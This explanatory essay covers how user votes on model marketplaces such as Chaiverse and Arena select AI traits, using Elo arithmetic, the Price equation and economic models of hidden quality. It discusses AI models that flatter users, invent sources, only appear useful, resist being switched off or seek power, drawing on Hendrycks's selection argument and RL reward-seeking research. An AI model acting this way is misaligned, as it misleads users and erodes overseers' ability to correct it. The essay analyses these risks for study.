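# What gets selected when third-party AI models compete for live user votes

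## How user votes become traffic on a marketplace of models

A model marketplace is a platform where AI models from several developers compete for traffic from the same users. Most of these models are large language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Some marketplaces let outside developers submit models, then send more traffic to the ones users like best.

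Suppose a developer uploads a chatbot she has trained to tell livelier stories. The platform's software checks that it runs and answers quickly enough. A few minutes later, a user opens a new conversation and gets a reply from her model without seeing its name. The user writes back, asks for a different reply, or closes the app. The platform collects thousands of these reactions, ranks the model against its rivals, and uses the rank to decide how many people the model will serve from then on. Chai, a company whose chat app runs outside developers' models through a platform named Chaiverse, designed its system so that developers would start to receive feedback within roughly five minutes of submission.

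A vote here is any user signal that changes a model's rank. Clicking a thumbs-up is a vote, and so is staying in the conversation for another ten minutes, even if the user doesn't know it counts.

### Fine-tunes and A/B tests

Submitted models are usually fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further on extra data to change their behaviour. Most developers cannot afford the computing power to train a large language model from scratch. At each step of fine-tuning, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After enough passages, the model writes more like its new data.

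The choice of fine-tuning data can greatly affect a model's replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Chai built a chatbot from GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion weights. Its replies were bland after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and more captivating after fine-tuning on novels and other literature, and the researchers kept the version trained on literature. Captivating prose is a trait, meaning a measurable habit of a model. Another trait is how often a model agrees with a user who is mistaken.

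A platform can run an A/B test to find out which of two versions users respond to better. It randomly assigns each user to one version, then compares what the groups do. Because assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the versions. Irvine and colleagues gave one group the plain chatbot and another a modified one, and followed them for at least twelve hours and 20,000 chat sessions. They tested the most promising versions for longer, with at least 10,000 new users in each group over thirty days. They compared only groups tested at the same time, because the app's audience changed with the hour and the season.

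An A/B test measures the whole experience of using a model, including its speed, so a fast model can beat a slower one that writes better. When the same researchers added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

### What each kind of vote registers

In a pairwise choice, a user types a prompt, reads two answers side by side and picks one. Arena, a public website that ranks models this way, hides the models' names until the user has chosen. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only these blind votes count toward the ranking. Users can notice small differences because they see both answers to the same prompt. But a single vote doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was, or whether both were poor. People also tend to ask questions whose answers they don't know, so they may vote for the more convincing answer when the other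 one is correct. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also recorded a bias toward the left-hand answer in one of the site's modes, and Arena now corrects for it statistically.

A star rating judges one reply on its own, so in principle it can distinguish a good reply from one that is only better than a bad alternative. When Chai asked for ratings of one to four stars on 5% of replies, 84.3% of the ratings were four stars and only 1.6% were one star. Because users rate so generously, ratings are better at identifying bad replies than at ranking good ones. Irvine and colleagues found evidence of this when they used ratings to choose which replies to show. Favouring replies likely to get three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while favouring likely four-star replies lengthened them by 1.2%, within the margin of error.

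Many chat apps have a retry button, which discards a reply and generates another. Retrying takes almost no effort and is part of ordinary use, so platforms record a great many retries. A retry indicates that the user was dissatisfied with a particular reply, but not why. The absence of a retry is harder to interpret. For their retry labels, Irvine and colleagues counted any reply that the user did not regenerate as satisfactory, even if the user had closed the app out of boredom with it.

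Time spent can be measured in several ways. One is conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. Another, from the Chai paper *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), is the average time spent per visiting user, which the company compares between a test group and a control group. Both measure engagement, or how much people use a product. A long session may mean that the user was enjoying a story, that the model needed six attempts to produce a working spreadsheet formula, or that the user kept going despite wanting to stop.

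Data on return visits takes the longest to collect. Platforms usually measure day-30 retention, the share of users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation, which requires keeping the same people on the same model for a month. The delay is useful because it gives users time to regret the time they spent or discover that the advice was wrong, and to stop returning. But retention doesn't distinguish satisfied users from habitual ones or show why users leave.

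These signals do not all favour the same models. Irvine and colleagues tested this with a reward model, a second, smaller model that scores the chatbot's replies. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user received the one with the highest score. The researchers trained three reward models on different votes, used each with a separate group of new users, and after thirty days compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

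| Replies the reward model favoured | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those after which the user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Those the user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Those that meet both conditions | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Training on continued chat made conversations much longer, but training on retries produced about twice the gain in returning users while barely lengthening conversations. The version trained on continued chat would therefore rank first by conversation length and last by retention. The retention figures have a margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points.

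Older data also suggest that time spent and return visits are separate votes. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined how people used Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran before the current generation of models. The 10% of users with the longest sessions came back for fewer sessions than average, and the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions. This correlation may reflect differences between users more than any effect of long conversations. *Blending Is All You Need* prefers time spent as a measure because retention may not match the metrics of true interest. Chai (2024) also considered an adjustable weighted sum of retries, ratings and conversation length, which would give whoever sets the weights a large say in which models win.

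None of these votes captures delayed harm, which appears after the vote is cast. A user may give tax advice four stars in March and learn from the tax office in November that it was wrong. Return visits could reflect some delayed harm if it occurs within the month and the user traces it to the model, but they don't reflect harm to people who aren't users.

### From votes to a score

Pairwise choices have to become a ranking somehow. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a single strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, A wins three times in four. Leaderboards usually express strength on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a rating of R corresponds to a strength of 10^(R/400). Putting this into the fraction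 and dividing top and bottom by A's strength gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing. If model A leads model B by 35 points, the exponent is −35/400, or −0.0875. Ten to that power is about 0.818, and 1 divided by 1.818 is 0.55, so A wins about 55% of votes. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 64% for a lead of 100 points and about 76% for a lead of 200. At 400 points the odds are ten to one.

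An Arena score is a rating of this kind, which software fits by finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and more than nine million votes. The gaps at the top were small. The first model had 1,527 points and the fifteenth had 1,493, so by the formula the fifteenth would still win about 45% of comparisons against the leader. Gaps of this size also take many votes to establish. A thousand direct votes between two closely matched models leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, or roughly 20 rating points.

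The formula rests on assumptions that may not hold in a marketplace. Arena's founders, then working under the name LMSYS, at first updated scores after every vote, as chess federations do after games. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why they changed to Bradley–Terry. Chess players improve and decline, but most models stay the same, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter, and ignoring it makes the ratings steadier. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. But a company can replace the model behind a name. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the older version scored 1,201 and the newer 1,152, which implies that the older one would win about 57% of votes between the two. LMSYS could not tell at the time whether users really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and prompts had shifted.

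A single strength score also averages over everyone who votes. A model that programmers love and novelists dislike can get the same score as one that both groups find acceptable.

### Leaderboard, store and router

The effect of a model's rank depends on how the platform is built. A leaderboard publishes the ranking and leaves other people to act on it. Arena does show models to users to collect votes, but a model's rank has limited influence on how often it appears. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, each public model typically has the same chance of appearing in a comparison, with some extra exposure for new or leading models, and the scoring adjusts for the difference. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the ranking when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). A customer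 may then buy the model, or a developer may imitate it, but in each case someone has looked at the score and made a decision, possibly using other evidence too.

In a store, users choose for themselves from a list. The app directory inside ChatGPT works this way, although it lists apps rather than models. Developers submit apps, OpenAI reviews them, and users can see each app's name and description before choosing. Popularity still matters, because people tend to pick from the top of a list. A store can also direct traffic itself by promoting some apps over others. According to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, apps that do well with users may get a more prominent place in the directory or a recommendation from ChatGPT.

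A routing platform directs all of the traffic. A router is software that decides which model answers a given prompt. *RouterArena* (2025), a project for comparing routers, describes the job as recognising what a query is about and sending it to an appropriate model at minimal cost. Votes can indicate which model is appropriate. In the service described in Arena's *Routing Modes*, a programmer writes "auto" in place of a model name, and the software picks a model using live leaderboard rankings, speed and cost. Chai's router resembles a video site's recommendation system, except that it chooses models instead of videos. Its main measure of success is screen time.

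When a router assigns prompts by rank, users' votes determine which models get traffic, and that traffic produces the next votes, without anyone having to read a leaderboard or choose from a list. Routing can also turn a slight preference into a large difference in use. If two models are 35 points apart, a leaderboard that samples evenly shows both equally often. A router that always picks the higher score sends every prompt to one of them, although the other would win 45 comparisons in 100. Most real routers also weigh price, speed and the type of prompt, but any router that follows votes shifts traffic toward the higher-rated model.

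A model that loses its traffic also stops collecting votes, so an early mistake in the ranking may go undetected unless the platform sets aside some conversations for testing. Chai did this with a "beta mode", in which users who had agreed to share their conversations usually talked to the most recently submitted models. Developers have reason to respond to the ranking because Chai has offered cash prizes based on leaderboard position, and they can download feedback on their models before trying again.

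Such a platform exerts selection pressure, meaning that its ranking rule tends to make some traits more common among the models that get traffic, whether or not anyone intends this. If users even slightly prefer answers that flatter them, and the platform routes prompts according to their votes, flattering models will answer more of them. The same mechanism favours clear explanations and working code if those win votes.

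The traits that become common under this arrangement may not be the ones users would want on reflection, because people do not always choose what they would later endorse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of platforms whose users have such inconsistent preferences. It shows that maximising engagement can fail to maximise what users value, although engagement is a good proxy on some platforms and for some kinds of content.

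## The evolutionary argument and its arithmetic

Selection pressure is a term from evolutionary biology, but natural selection doesn't require genes or living things. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions that are enough to produce it: individuals in a population differ (variation), later individuals resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some kinds survive or reproduce at higher rates than others (differential fitness).

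A model marketplace can meet all three conditions. Models vary because developers fine-tune them on different data, and they succeed unequally because the ranking rule sends more traffic to models that win more votes. Inheritance is less obvious because models don't have offspring. In the simplest case, a successful model stays in use. Developers can also fine-tune it further, train a new model on its outputs, or copy its recipe. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution needs only this kind of similarity between successive versions. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse architectures and datasets that worked before.

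None of this requires a model to intend anything. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has to get from an ant into a grazing animal. The fluke makes its ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where cattle are likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this. Flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants, so the trait spread. A flattering model can likewise take over a marketplace without aiming to, and its developer may not know that it flatters.

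### A 55% win rate over 44 rounds

Suppose a marketplace has two variants of one model, one that flatters users and one that is candid. The flattering variant starts with 10% of the traffic and wins 55% of votes against the candid one, the win rate implied by a lead of 35 Arena points. In each round of voting, a variant meets opponents in proportion to their traffic, so it sometimes meets a copy of itself and wins half of those votes. After each round, the platform multiplies each variant's share of traffic by its average win rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

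In the first round, the flattering variant meets the candid one 90% of the time and itself 10% of the time. Its average win rate is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 54.5%. The candid variant's is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 49.5%. Across all traffic the average is exactly 50%, because every vote has one winner and one loser. The flattering variant's new share is therefore 10% × 54.5/50, or 10.9%. For any share p, the same steps give:

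change in share = 0.1 × p × (1 − p)

The variant gains the most traffic per round when it already has half, and gains little when it has almost none or almost all. The table compares this rule with one that gives all the traffic to whichever variant won more votes.

| Rounds completed | Flattering variant's share, proportional rule | Flattering variant's share, leader takes all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10% |
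| 1 | 10.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 100% |
| 22 | 48.8% | 100% |
| 23 | 51.3% | 100% |
| 30 | 68.1% | 100% |
| 44 | 90.0% | 100% |

Under the proportional rule, the flattering variant takes 44 rounds to grow from 10% to 90% of the traffic. If it started at 1%, it would first need about 25 rounds to reach 10%. If its win rate were only 51%, it would take about 110 rounds to grow from 10% to half the traffic. If the platform updates traffic daily, 44 rounds last about six weeks, and if it updates quarterly, they last eleven years.

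When the leader takes all the traffic, a 51% win rate brings as much traffic as a 90% one, provided there are enough votes to identify the leader. With few votes, luck can decide the outcome. If the platform collected only 100 votes between the two variants, the candid one would come out ahead about 13% of the time. Under the proportional rule, a variant loses only part of its share in one unlucky round, and the operator has weeks to notice what is spreading. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses "intensity of selection" for, among other things, how quickly users adopt or discard AI agents, and describes it as crucial for predicting outcomes.

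The example assumes that the flattering variant always wins 55% of votes, but users might tire of compliments once every model flatters them. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, where the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is. Suppose the flattering variant's win rate fell steadily from 55% when it was rare to 45% when it had almost all the traffic. It would then stop growing at half the traffic. Hammond and colleagues suggest that researchers work out which such concepts from evolutionary game theory apply to AI systems.

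### The Price equation

The traffic example has only two variants, and each either flatters or doesn't. Real marketplaces have many models with different amounts of each trait. An equation that George Price published in 1970 handles the general case. It gives the change in the average amount of a trait from one round to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait a model has, and w is the model's new share of traffic divided by its old share, so a w of 1.09 means its share grew by 9%. Δz is any change in the model's own trait between rounds. E is an average weighted by each model's current traffic.

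The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between growth and the trait. It is positive if models with more of the trait tend to gain traffic and negative if they tend to lose it. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), covers changes inside the models. When a developer replaces a flattering model with a more candid successor, average flattery falls even if no traffic moves.

In the example, the flattering variant has z = 1 and w = 1.09, and the candid one has z = 0 and w = 0.99. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z, which is (0.1 × 1.09) − (1 × 0.1), or 0.009. Neither variant changes between rounds, so the transmission term is zero. Average flattery should therefore rise by 0.9 percentage points, from 10% to 10.9%, as it did.

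The Price equation does not depend on biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models from the definition of an average. The average trait is E(z) before a round and E(w × (z + Δz)) after it, so the change is E(w × z) − E(z) + E(w × Δz). Because shares add up to 100% before and after the round, w averages 1, and the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the equation to describe natural selection and most of the common algorithms for training neural networks in a single framework.

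The Price equation is always true because it follows from definitions, but it doesn't explain why users prefer one model to another. It also can't predict the next round without an assumption about how people will vote.

### Traits that spread without winning votes

The selection term is positive whenever a trait is positively correlated with gaining traffic, even if users didn't notice the trait when they voted. Suppose the flattering variant cites a nonexistent source in 6% of its replies, the candid variant does so in 2%, and users never check. At the start, 2.4% of all replies on the platform cite a nonexistent source. After 44 rounds, 5.6% do, because users' votes for flattery have moved traffic to the variant that invents sources more often.

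Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and they studied it in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers, software scores them, and the model's weights change to make high-scoring answers more probable. The competitors here are possible answers instead of models. The researchers began with an artificial case with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Some answers had an arbitrary trait, but the reward depended only on quality. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones.

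They then trained a small language model, with about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 90% of the time in some training runs and 10% in others. When suggestions are usually right, a model that follows them usually earns the reward. The researchers measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy. The experiment tested a narrow kind of sycophancy in a very small model, with only three runs for each setting, but it is direct evidence that the equation can track a trait that isn't part of the reward.

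The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in similar terms. It reports that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that a behaviour can become much more or less common during training. Beam's developers predicted the results more accurately by combining how common a behaviour was at the start with its advantage under the reward. Their equation contains the same p × (1 − p) as the traffic example.

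Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures cause this. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as quantities that researchers can measure and compare. Much of the debate about them has so far relied on qualitative arguments. An earlier piece, *Physics of RL*, uses a simple mathematical model to study one possible pressure, training variety. In that model, more varied training makes an AI more likely to become reward-seeking, meaning that it works out what earns reward and does that.

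A marketplace could be similar, since its users bring everything from tax questions to love stories. Flattery might do well there because it works on almost any topic, while skill at tax law wins votes only on tax questions. But nobody has shown this for marketplace votes, and the training results concern changes inside one model.

### From popular models to selfish ones

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, takes the evolutionary argument much further. He is mainly concerned with future AI agents that can act with little supervision. He argues that competition will push companies and governments to let these agents make more decisions and to check them less. The agents will vary, because different organisations will give them different goals and restrictions. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less restricted agent will tend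 to achieve more, and people will copy it. He argues that over many generations this process is likely to make the most influential AIs selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, with or without a conscious motive.

He also lists traits that could help an AI spread, including being useful, only appearing useful, making itself hard to switch off, and gaining power. He expects sycophancy because people reward an AI for saying what they believe is true, so when they are wrong they reward false statements.

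Competition for votes favours some of these traits more clearly than others. It favours appearing useful, because a user comparing two answers can only judge how useful they appear at the time. The link to resisting being switched off is less direct, but a platform that ranks models by return visits could favour a mild form of it, in which users find a model hard to give up. It is much harder to see how votes on single answers would favour seeking power, unless that trait happened to come with another that users liked.

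Hammond and colleagues are more cautious. They compare the training of one model to the development of a single organism, and people's choices about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. They consider training the most important selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but think replacement by users and developers after release could become more relevant. They also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts. How companies compete and whether that helps users are questions for economics.

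Hammond and colleagues worry that selection on relative performance, where one agent's loss is another's gain, could favour aggression, dishonesty and spite. A marketplace does rank models relative to each other, since one model's share can grow only if another's shrinks. But users usually just compare the submitted models, which gives the models no way to harm each other directly. Dishonesty towards the user is the more plausible risk, and Hammond and colleagues also note that human preferences may reinforce sycophantic interactions.

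They also report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes suggesting that the outcome of selection depends on the models it starts with. Populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a repeated game in which agents could cooperate or look after themselves, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. The Claude populations kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Cooperation in the GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and in the Gemini populations it was often below 60%.

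### Breeding instead of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but say this shows very little. The conditions are a minimum, and a process can meet them while differing greatly from evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares such processes along several dimensions, including how faithfully copies are made and how smoothly small changes affect success.

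Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference from natural selection is that people direct AI development. Engineers partly understand their systems and can predict some effects of a change, so they can make large leaps, whereas natural selection mostly works through small variations. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and often favour docile ones. Competition among the animals can be ruthless without producing aggression if breeders reject aggressive animals. They agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own, natural selection among them could be very dangerous.

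Boudry defends this position again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), where he also rejects a separate argument for expecting selfish AI. That argument holds that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself. He says it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

Hendrycks's 2023 paper answers part of this objection. He grants that humans oversee AI development but argues that competition decides which designs succeed, so careful developers can lose out to careless ones. But customers and regulators can also reject dangerous products. A marketplace seems more like domestication than life in the wild, which weakens the case that voting will produce power-hungry models. The comparison is much less reassuring about flattery, because users are the breeders and may choose it. Breeding also has side effects. Soubki and colleagues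 quote Darwin's remark that someone who selects one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure".

Deliberate design can speed up the spread of a trait as well as prevent it. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful, but a developer who wants a higher rank can study which answers win and train for them. In the traffic example, suppose the candid variant's developer adjusts the next version slightly toward popular taste, so that it flatters in 1% of its replies. The transmission term is then 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.009. That adds as much flattery to the platform in one round as the voting did.

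An operator can also change the ranking rule, which has no real equivalent in nature. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that its equation accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. A marketplace could similarly subtract points for flattery. A gradual rule takes as long to reverse a trend as it took to create it, so timing matters. If the flattering variant already has 90% of the traffic when the operator changes the rule, and the candid variant then wins by the same margin, the flattering variant will still have about half the traffic 22 rounds later.

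Selection works faster when operators remove models. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed copies of an AI system as a family that grows or shrinks depending on which copies people keep. All copies face the same conditions at once, so if they all do the wrong thing in one generation, none are left, however well the family did before. If an operator reliably removed models after serious failures, a trait that won votes in most rounds could still lose in the long run.

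Weak inheritance would also limit selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI developers borrow ideas from many sources, which mixes the lines of descent and makes natural selection less effective. This is a good reason to doubt that a marketplace would gradually develop something as complex as a strategy for avoiding shutdown. But a simple habit such as agreeing with users doesn't need a clear line of descent, and borrowing between developers can help it spread.

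Flattery also has to survive from one version to the next. Suppose the flattering variant's developer releases a new version every round, and each new version loses 5% of the flattery. In the first round, voting adds 0.9 percentage points to average flattery and the new version removes about 0.5, so flattery still grows, but more slowly. If each new version loses 10%, the releases remove about 1.1 points and flattery declines, even though the flattering variant keeps winning 55% of the votes. In that round, average flattery stays level if the new version loses about 8%. A model that stays on the platform unchanged loses no flattery, so the result depends on how often developers on a platform such as Chaiverse replace their models and how much of the old model they reuse.

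## When market competition helps users and when it harms them

Economists usually see selection among competitors as a reason for optimism. When Armen Alchian wrote *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), economists assumed that companies maximise profit, and critics objected that managers don't know enough to do so. Alchian replied with an evolutionary argument that doesn't require managers to have foresight. Companies try different things, the unprofitable ones close, and the survivors are those that came close to maximising profit, "by luck or by design" in the words of Econlib's biography of him. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, credit him with anticipating behavioural economics because he denied that real firms could be the rational calculators described in textbooks.

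Alchian predicts only that profitable companies survive, and he assumes nothing about what buyers can observe. This selection benefits buyers if they can recognise good service and pay for it. If they can't, the surviving companies may be good at something other than service.

### Reputation

A seller may keep quality up even when buyers discover it only after paying. Cutting quality brings a one-time gain but loses repeat customers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out that keeping quality up is more profitable if the lost future profits, discounted to today's value, exceed that gain.

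Suppose a developer earns $1,000 a month above her costs and values each month's income 1% less than the previous month's. Her future profits are worth about $100,000 today. If secretly switching to a cheaper model would save her $30,000 before users noticed and left, she would lose more than she gained. But if price competition had cut her profit to $200 a month, she would have only about $20,000 to lose, and she would profit by cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that reputation deters cheating only when prices stay some way above cost, and generally above the level that perfect competition would produce. They also regard heavy advertising as a sign of reliability, because a company that cheats loses what it spent on building its name.

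This argument assumes that buyers eventually notice poor quality and stop buying. If only a quarter of the first developer's users ever noticed the switch, she would lose about $25,000 and save $30,000. The argument also assumes that she cannot start again under a new name. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the market for language models increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose.

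### Hidden quality

When buyers can't judge quality before paying, good products may disappear from the market. The classic example is the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are lemons, or cars with hidden faults. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000, so owners of good cars won't sell. Once buyers realise that only lemons are left, the price falls to $4,000 or less. No good cars are sold, even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

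The mechanism requires a price and sellers who withdraw when the price is too low, so it fits free chat apps less well than paid AI services in which the careful model costs more to run. If customers can't tell that a model checks its sources, they won't pay extra for it, and its developer has a reason to drop the checking.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a user study that recreates a lemons market, where buyers can't judge quality before they buy, using AI systems that all have the same price. The study varies how much people are told about the systems' quality. In the theory behind the study, full disclosure solves the problem. Without disclosure, people have to learn from repeated use, which works only if they can see how the answers turned out.

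Users can't reliably judge the quality of some services, even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for such products. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and experience goods, such as wine, which people can judge after trying them.

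Fraud is easy with credence goods because the seller is also the expert who tells the buyer what she needs. A mechanic can falsely say that the brake shoes are worn and replace them. The brakes work afterwards, as they would have anyway, so the customer is satisfied and comes back, and the mechanic's reputation doesn't suffer. Complaints can also be unfair. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was healthy at the last check-up.

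Many chatbot answers are experience goods, which users can judge once they have used them. A user knows whether a joke was funny or a spreadsheet formula worked. Medical reassurance is closer to a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Most moles are harmless, so most people whose chatbot tells them not to see a doctor about a mole will be fine, and they may all vote for that answer even if the chatbot had no basis for it.

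*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) identifies liability as the only institution that reliably sustains credence-goods markets, although enforcement in real markets is imperfect. Its experiments compare markets with and without liability rules, using language models as some of the experts.

### Why an honest competitor may not win

If sellers are hiding something, a rival could expose them and take their customers. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why this may fail. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make. Its ink costs $20 to make and sells for $80. Half the buyers forget about ink when they choose a printer, and later pay the $80. The other half plan ahead and have their cartridges refilled elsewhere for $30. The manufacturer earns $60 on ink from each forgetful buyer, or $30 per printer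 on average, so competition pushes the printer's price down to $70. Informed buyers pay $100 in total and forgetful ones pay $150.

An honest manufacturer now offers a $100 printer with $20 ink and advertises that its rivals' ink is overpriced. Informed buyers don't switch, because they already pay a total of $100 and the honest firm's total is $120. Forgetful buyers who see the advertisement become informed, and their best deal is now a rival's $70 printer with refills, so the honest firm has paid for advertising that sends them to a rival. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It requires that some buyers overlook the extra cost and that those who notice it have a close substitute. Under these conditions, Gabaix and Laibson find that hidden costs can persist in highly competitive markets, even when advertising is free.

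Chatbot answers have no separately priced add-on like printer ink, so the economic model doesn't apply directly. But it suggests why a candid developer may gain little by warning people that rival models flatter them. Users who know about the flattery can still enjoy it and check anything important elsewhere.

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue more generally that competitive markets produce deception for the same reason they produce useful goods. Entrepreneurs look for unusually profitable opportunities. If exploiting a common weakness is one of them, somebody will do it, and a seller who refuses leaves the profit to another. Akerlof and Shiller use "phishing" to mean getting people to act in the seller's interest and against their own. According to the Independent Institute's review, its targets include people misled by emotion or bias as well as people who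 lack information.

This argument fits a marketplace of submitted models well. If flattery wins votes, one developer's restraint won't keep it off the platform, particularly where anyone can enter a model within minutes. But the claim is very broad. In a review for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling wrote that the book left him with more questions than answers. One difficulty is that honest sellers look for ways to profit too. If users could recognise a candid model and preferred it, developers could also profit by offering one. The claim is strongest where users can't easily see the harm when they choose.

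### Seven now or eight now

Suppose a candid answer is worth 7 to a user now and 0 later. A flattering answer is worth 8 now, because it is more pleasant to read, and −3 later, because the user acts on bad advice. She votes right after reading, so she picks the flattering answer and ends up with 5 in total instead of 7.

Competition can make this worse. Suppose developers can keep adding flattery, and each addition raises an answer's value by one point now but lowers it by three points later.

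| Answer | Worth now | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Slightly flattering | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| More flattering | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Very flattering | 10 | −9 | 1 |

A rival can overtake the leading model by flattering users more. A developer with no rivals might also flatter its users, but it wouldn't have to do so to keep them.

In this example, the candid answer wins instead if voters take into account more than a third of the later harm. If they take into account a fraction k of it, they rate the slightly flattering answer at 8 − 3k, which is below the candid answer's 7 when k is more than one third. The same threshold applies to every row.

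How knowledge is distributed among voters also matters. If 40% of users foresee all of the harm and the rest foresee none, voters on average take 40% of it into account. Yet the flattering answer wins 60% of pairwise votes, because every vote counts equally, however strong the preference behind it.

### Competition between biased providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that competition can protect users even when no provider aims to serve their interests. In the paper's model, a user must choose an action without knowing all the facts. Several AI providers know more than she does, and each wants to influence her choice.

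Their main condition, market alignment, is that some weighted average of the providers' interests nearly matches the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is the user's utility from action a when the facts are y, and U₁ to Uₖ are the utilities of the k providers. The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest mismatch across all actions and facts. No single provider's utility has to be close to the user's.

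Suppose a doctor uses models built by two drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, but also gains 0.2 points when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.2 when she prescribes its rival's. The commercial parts cancel out, so the average of the two companies' interests is exactly the patient's benefit.

In the version closest to a marketplace, providers first commit to their models, and the user then works out how useful each would be to her on average and picks one. Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, she does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly loyal provider. If benefits run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

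Suppose the user were more than 2ε worse off than she would be with a loyal provider's model. Any provider could win her over by offering that model. If none does, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one the loyal provider's model would produce. But a weighted average of the providers' interests matches hers to within ε, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

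When the user consults all the models instead of choosing one, the same guarantee needs an extra condition. That condition holds if a loyal model could teach her the best action. Another version of the guarantee allows for users who sometimes choose badly, but it has them report their beliefs honestly and adds terms to the possible loss.

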